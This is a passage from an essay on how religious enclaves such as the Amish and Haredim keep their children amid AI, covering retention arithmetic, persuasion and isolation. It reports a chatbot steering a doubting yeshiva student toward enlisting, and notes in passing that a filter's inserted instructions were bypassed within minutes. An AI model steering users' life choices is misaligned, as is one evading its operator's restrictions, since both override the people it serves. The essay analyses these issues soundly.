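Better evidence would come from a change in access unrelated to anyone's doubts. Suppose a phone company covered one village five years before a similar one because of where it could build a mast. If both villages had lost the same share of their young people until then, and the first lost more during those five years, the internet would be a likely cause. The result still might not apply to AI, which can answer a question a teenager would be afraid to post on a forum.

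### Keeping the children by changing the rules

A community can lose children by refusing a technology. If Ian Wengerd's church had insisted on fax machines, 30 people might have needed new jobs. Evidence from Geauga County suggests that young Amish men stay when they can earn a living in a way their church respects. Accepting technology does not always help, since the New Order Amish accept more than their stricter neighbours and keep fewer of their children. But leaders have good reason to relax a particular rule if they see it driving people away.

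Communities that allow some technology may find it hard to stop there. The Haredi leadership began with a ban on the internet, moved to filters, and now debates how much AI people need for work. Each step was reasonable given the one before. A man from the Lithuanian community told Spiriton that one of his rabbis had said it was no longer possible even to discuss banning the internet.

A retention rate does not show this kind of change. Suppose an enclave of 1,000 adults has three children per woman and keeps 90 percent of its children, but only 70 percent of those who stay live by the founders' rules. The others remain members, and their descendants never return to the old rules. The community grows by 35 percent a generation. The share of children from strict families who stay and keep the rules is only

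0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent,

which is below the break-even rate of 67 percent. After five generations the enclave has about 4,500 adults, of whom about 750 still live as the founders intended. Its leaders could report excellent retention throughout.

An enclave should therefore count both groups, which requires a test for whether someone is living by the founders' rules. The test is simple if the founders thought any use of AI was wrong, but most objectors seem to have a different concern. Amish leaders told Ems they worried that new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose (*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*). The Lakewood rabbis wanted men to study Torah through their own effort. The leaders in both communities wanted people to keep doing certain things for themselves or for one another, whatever devices they owned.

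The founders could list the things members should keep doing themselves, such as teaching the children, advising a couple whose marriage is in trouble, settling quarrels, making the rules and sitting with the dying. Every ten years, the enclave would switch off all its AI for a month to see which of these its members could still do. It would also ask people whom they last went to for advice. If most of the things on the list stopped during the month, or if most people had gone to a machine for advice, the enclave would no longer be the community its founders set out to build.

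By this test, the Amish of Holmes County would do well. A month without chatbots would delay some contracts, and a few companies might lose orders, but schools, worship and visiting would continue. The Haredim could be closer to failing, even though their rabbis condemn AI more fiercely. Chuta told Spiriton that some people already ask AI instead of their rabbi. The AI gives them every opinion on a question of Jewish law, and he expects them to pick the easiest. A man who does this still wears the black hat and sends his sons to a Haredi school, but he has given up submission to rabbinic authority, one of the three principles by which Regev and Miletzky define Haredi life.

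The grandchildren could decide that the founders chose the wrong list, and they might be right. Amana's members openly voted to end communal life, so they knew what they were giving up. A regular test would let an enclave make the same kind of informed choice, instead of discovering forty years later that it had lost a skill such as teaching arithmetic.

### What AI persuasion could do to a 17-year-old

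Parents in an enclave might fear that an AI would talk their children into leaving. Suppose a girl of 17 who uses an AI for school work asks it whether she should leave. Even if the AI were very persuasive, her parents would have had 17 years to earn her trust. If she left, she might lose their company and the man she hoped to marry. It is hard to say whether argument alone would persuade her.

The AI might have more influence by telling her what life outside is like. Malki grew up believing that the outside world was monstrous, and she was too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave. She asked an AI about work, relationships and how to tell her parents. Former Amish people often got this sort of help from friends at work, so an AI could make leaving easier for someone who has no such friends, even if it were not especially persuasive.

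An AI that is only trying to help may still take a side. Spiriton's team used a strictly filtered computer in Bnei Brak to pose to a chatbot as a yeshiva student who was unsure about joining the army. Within minutes, it had encouraged him to enlist and given him contact details. In another conversation, it told a user who was afraid of hurting his family by leaving that he deserved to live his own truth. Nobody had designed it to recruit Haredim. Most people outside a religious enclave would find such advice kind and sensible, but it assumes that a person's own wishes should outweigh the community's, which the community disputes.

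The assumption that the AI society does not recruit is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the society could promise to send no missionaries and still supply a chatbot that answers every unhappy teenager as a liberal outsider would. An AI that presented the case for staying as well as the case for leaving would be fairer, though the elders might object even to that.

### Could AI make isolation work too well?

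Buck Shlegeris, the AI safety researcher worried about elders who never die, thinks AI could help enclaves last. He considers this possibility worth exploring but is not confident it will happen.

His argument starts with the outside world becoming more frightening. If AI labour is cheap enough, it becomes worthwhile to study each person closely and work out how to manipulate them. Entertainment could become much more addictive, and new social movements could spread faster. Parents who wanted to protect their children from this would often be right to worry.

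AI would also make isolation easier. Today a small religious group cannot produce enough good books and films to hold its members' attention, but an AI could write ten thousand novels that reflect the group's values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers. It could teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution. It could also read every message a child sends and step in at the first sign of doubt. Isolation now leaves children from closed communities with poor qualifications and low earnings, a disadvantage that would disappear if nobody needed to work.

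Shlegeris expects many people to accept such help. He thinks most people would keep a belief central to their identity even if a superhuman AI told them it was wrong, and would look for another AI that agreed with them. Some of his friends expect everyone to reason their way towards similar values eventually, but he thinks they wrongly assume that other people care about truth as much as they do.

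Shlegeris's argument is weak for an enclave that refuses AI, because it requires AI inside the enclave. A village that uses AI to teach its children, write its books and watch for doubters has given machines several jobs its founders would probably have wanted people to do. It might keep 99 percent of its children and still completely fail the test above. The argument applies much better to a church that objects to secular values but not to machines.

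Present filters also work far less well than he imagines. In Bnei Brak, the company that ran the filter had inserted instructions into the AI, and Spiriton's team got round them in minutes. Filtering may not always fail, because the company was trying to restrain a chatbot built for everybody. An AI trained for one community from the start might be much harder to manipulate. Haredim also remove strict filters because they need AI to earn a living, a reason that would disappear if everyone had an income without working.

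But even a perfect filter works only on the devices that have it. A teenager could get round it with a second phone, or by using the phone of a cousin outside. To close these gaps, the enclave would need to watch its members constantly. The Satmar leader asked his followers to inform on one another, and a monitoring AI could report on members without their help. Some families would probably leave because of this surveillance, and they might be the ones the enclave most needs to keep.

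The enclave would also depend on whoever made the AI. If an outside company updated the tutor so that it started mentioning evolution, the parents might not notice for years. An AI that managed everything the elders read could manipulate them as easily as the children, by gradually changing what they wanted to preserve.

If the method did work, a high retention rate would no longer be evidence that people liked living there. A girl who stays because an AI answered all her doubts before she could discuss them with anyone has had less of a choice than an Amish girl with a job in town. Ordinary parents also try to shape their children's beliefs, but they get tired and miss things, so their children also learn things their parents didn't choose to teach them.

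Parents could reply that the media outside would manipulate her just as thoroughly, so she would be no freer there. This is a good argument for shielding a ten-year-old from machines designed to addict her, but it doesn't justify hiding from an 18-year-old what life outside is like or how to leave. A fair exit would require some time with people, and perhaps an AI, independent of the enclave.

### People who call themselves AI Amish

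A few people have already begun to refuse AI and compare themselves to the Amish. *I Am Retiring from Tech to Live Offline* (Willison, 2026) quotes a typewritten letter in which Chad Whitacre, a software developer in Pennsylvania, announced his retirement from the industry in 2026. Whitacre plans to be "AI Amish", which he says also means giving up the internet. He will still drive a car and use electric light, and his aim is "Not 1780, but 1980". Earlier that year he had spent three days working with an AI coding tool for more than twelve hours a day. He found it intoxicating, and afterwards felt as if another person were sharing his thoughts.

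*The Sacred Triad*, an essay on the blog School of the Unconformed, proposes "AI-mish" limits for people who do not want to give up AI entirely. The limits are meant to protect thinking, relationships and the human spirit. People who adopt them would keep AI out of ordinary classrooms, never use it for friendship or personal advice, and write their own stories and love letters. Daniel Wengerd, who is Amish, used AI for his Valentine's note, which these limits would rule out.

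Wengerd's children are still much more likely to stay Amish than these abstainers' children are to keep refusing AI. His church decides together what to allow, and its members see whether he complies. His children speak a German dialect at home, and they will have to join the church if they want to marry within it. An AI-mish family makes its own rules and can drop them at any time without a neighbour noticing. A daughter could start using AI at 18 without losing a friend, and her school and employer might expect her to.

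The essay tells readers they need not become Amish, which makes its rules easier both to adopt and to abandon. It does advertise a weekend gathering at a Bruderhof, a Christian community whose members share their property. Such weekends might introduce people who later marry or buy land near each other. Until that happens, the abstainers have none of the supports that seem to keep Amish children in the church, except perhaps the parents' conviction.

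They may also have too few children to replace themselves, even if every child agreed with them. But such a movement can grow through converts instead of births. Many vegetarians have parents who eat meat, and refusing AI could similarly spread among adults who have tried it and disliked it, as Whitacre did. The movement could last for centuries even if no family abstained for three generations.
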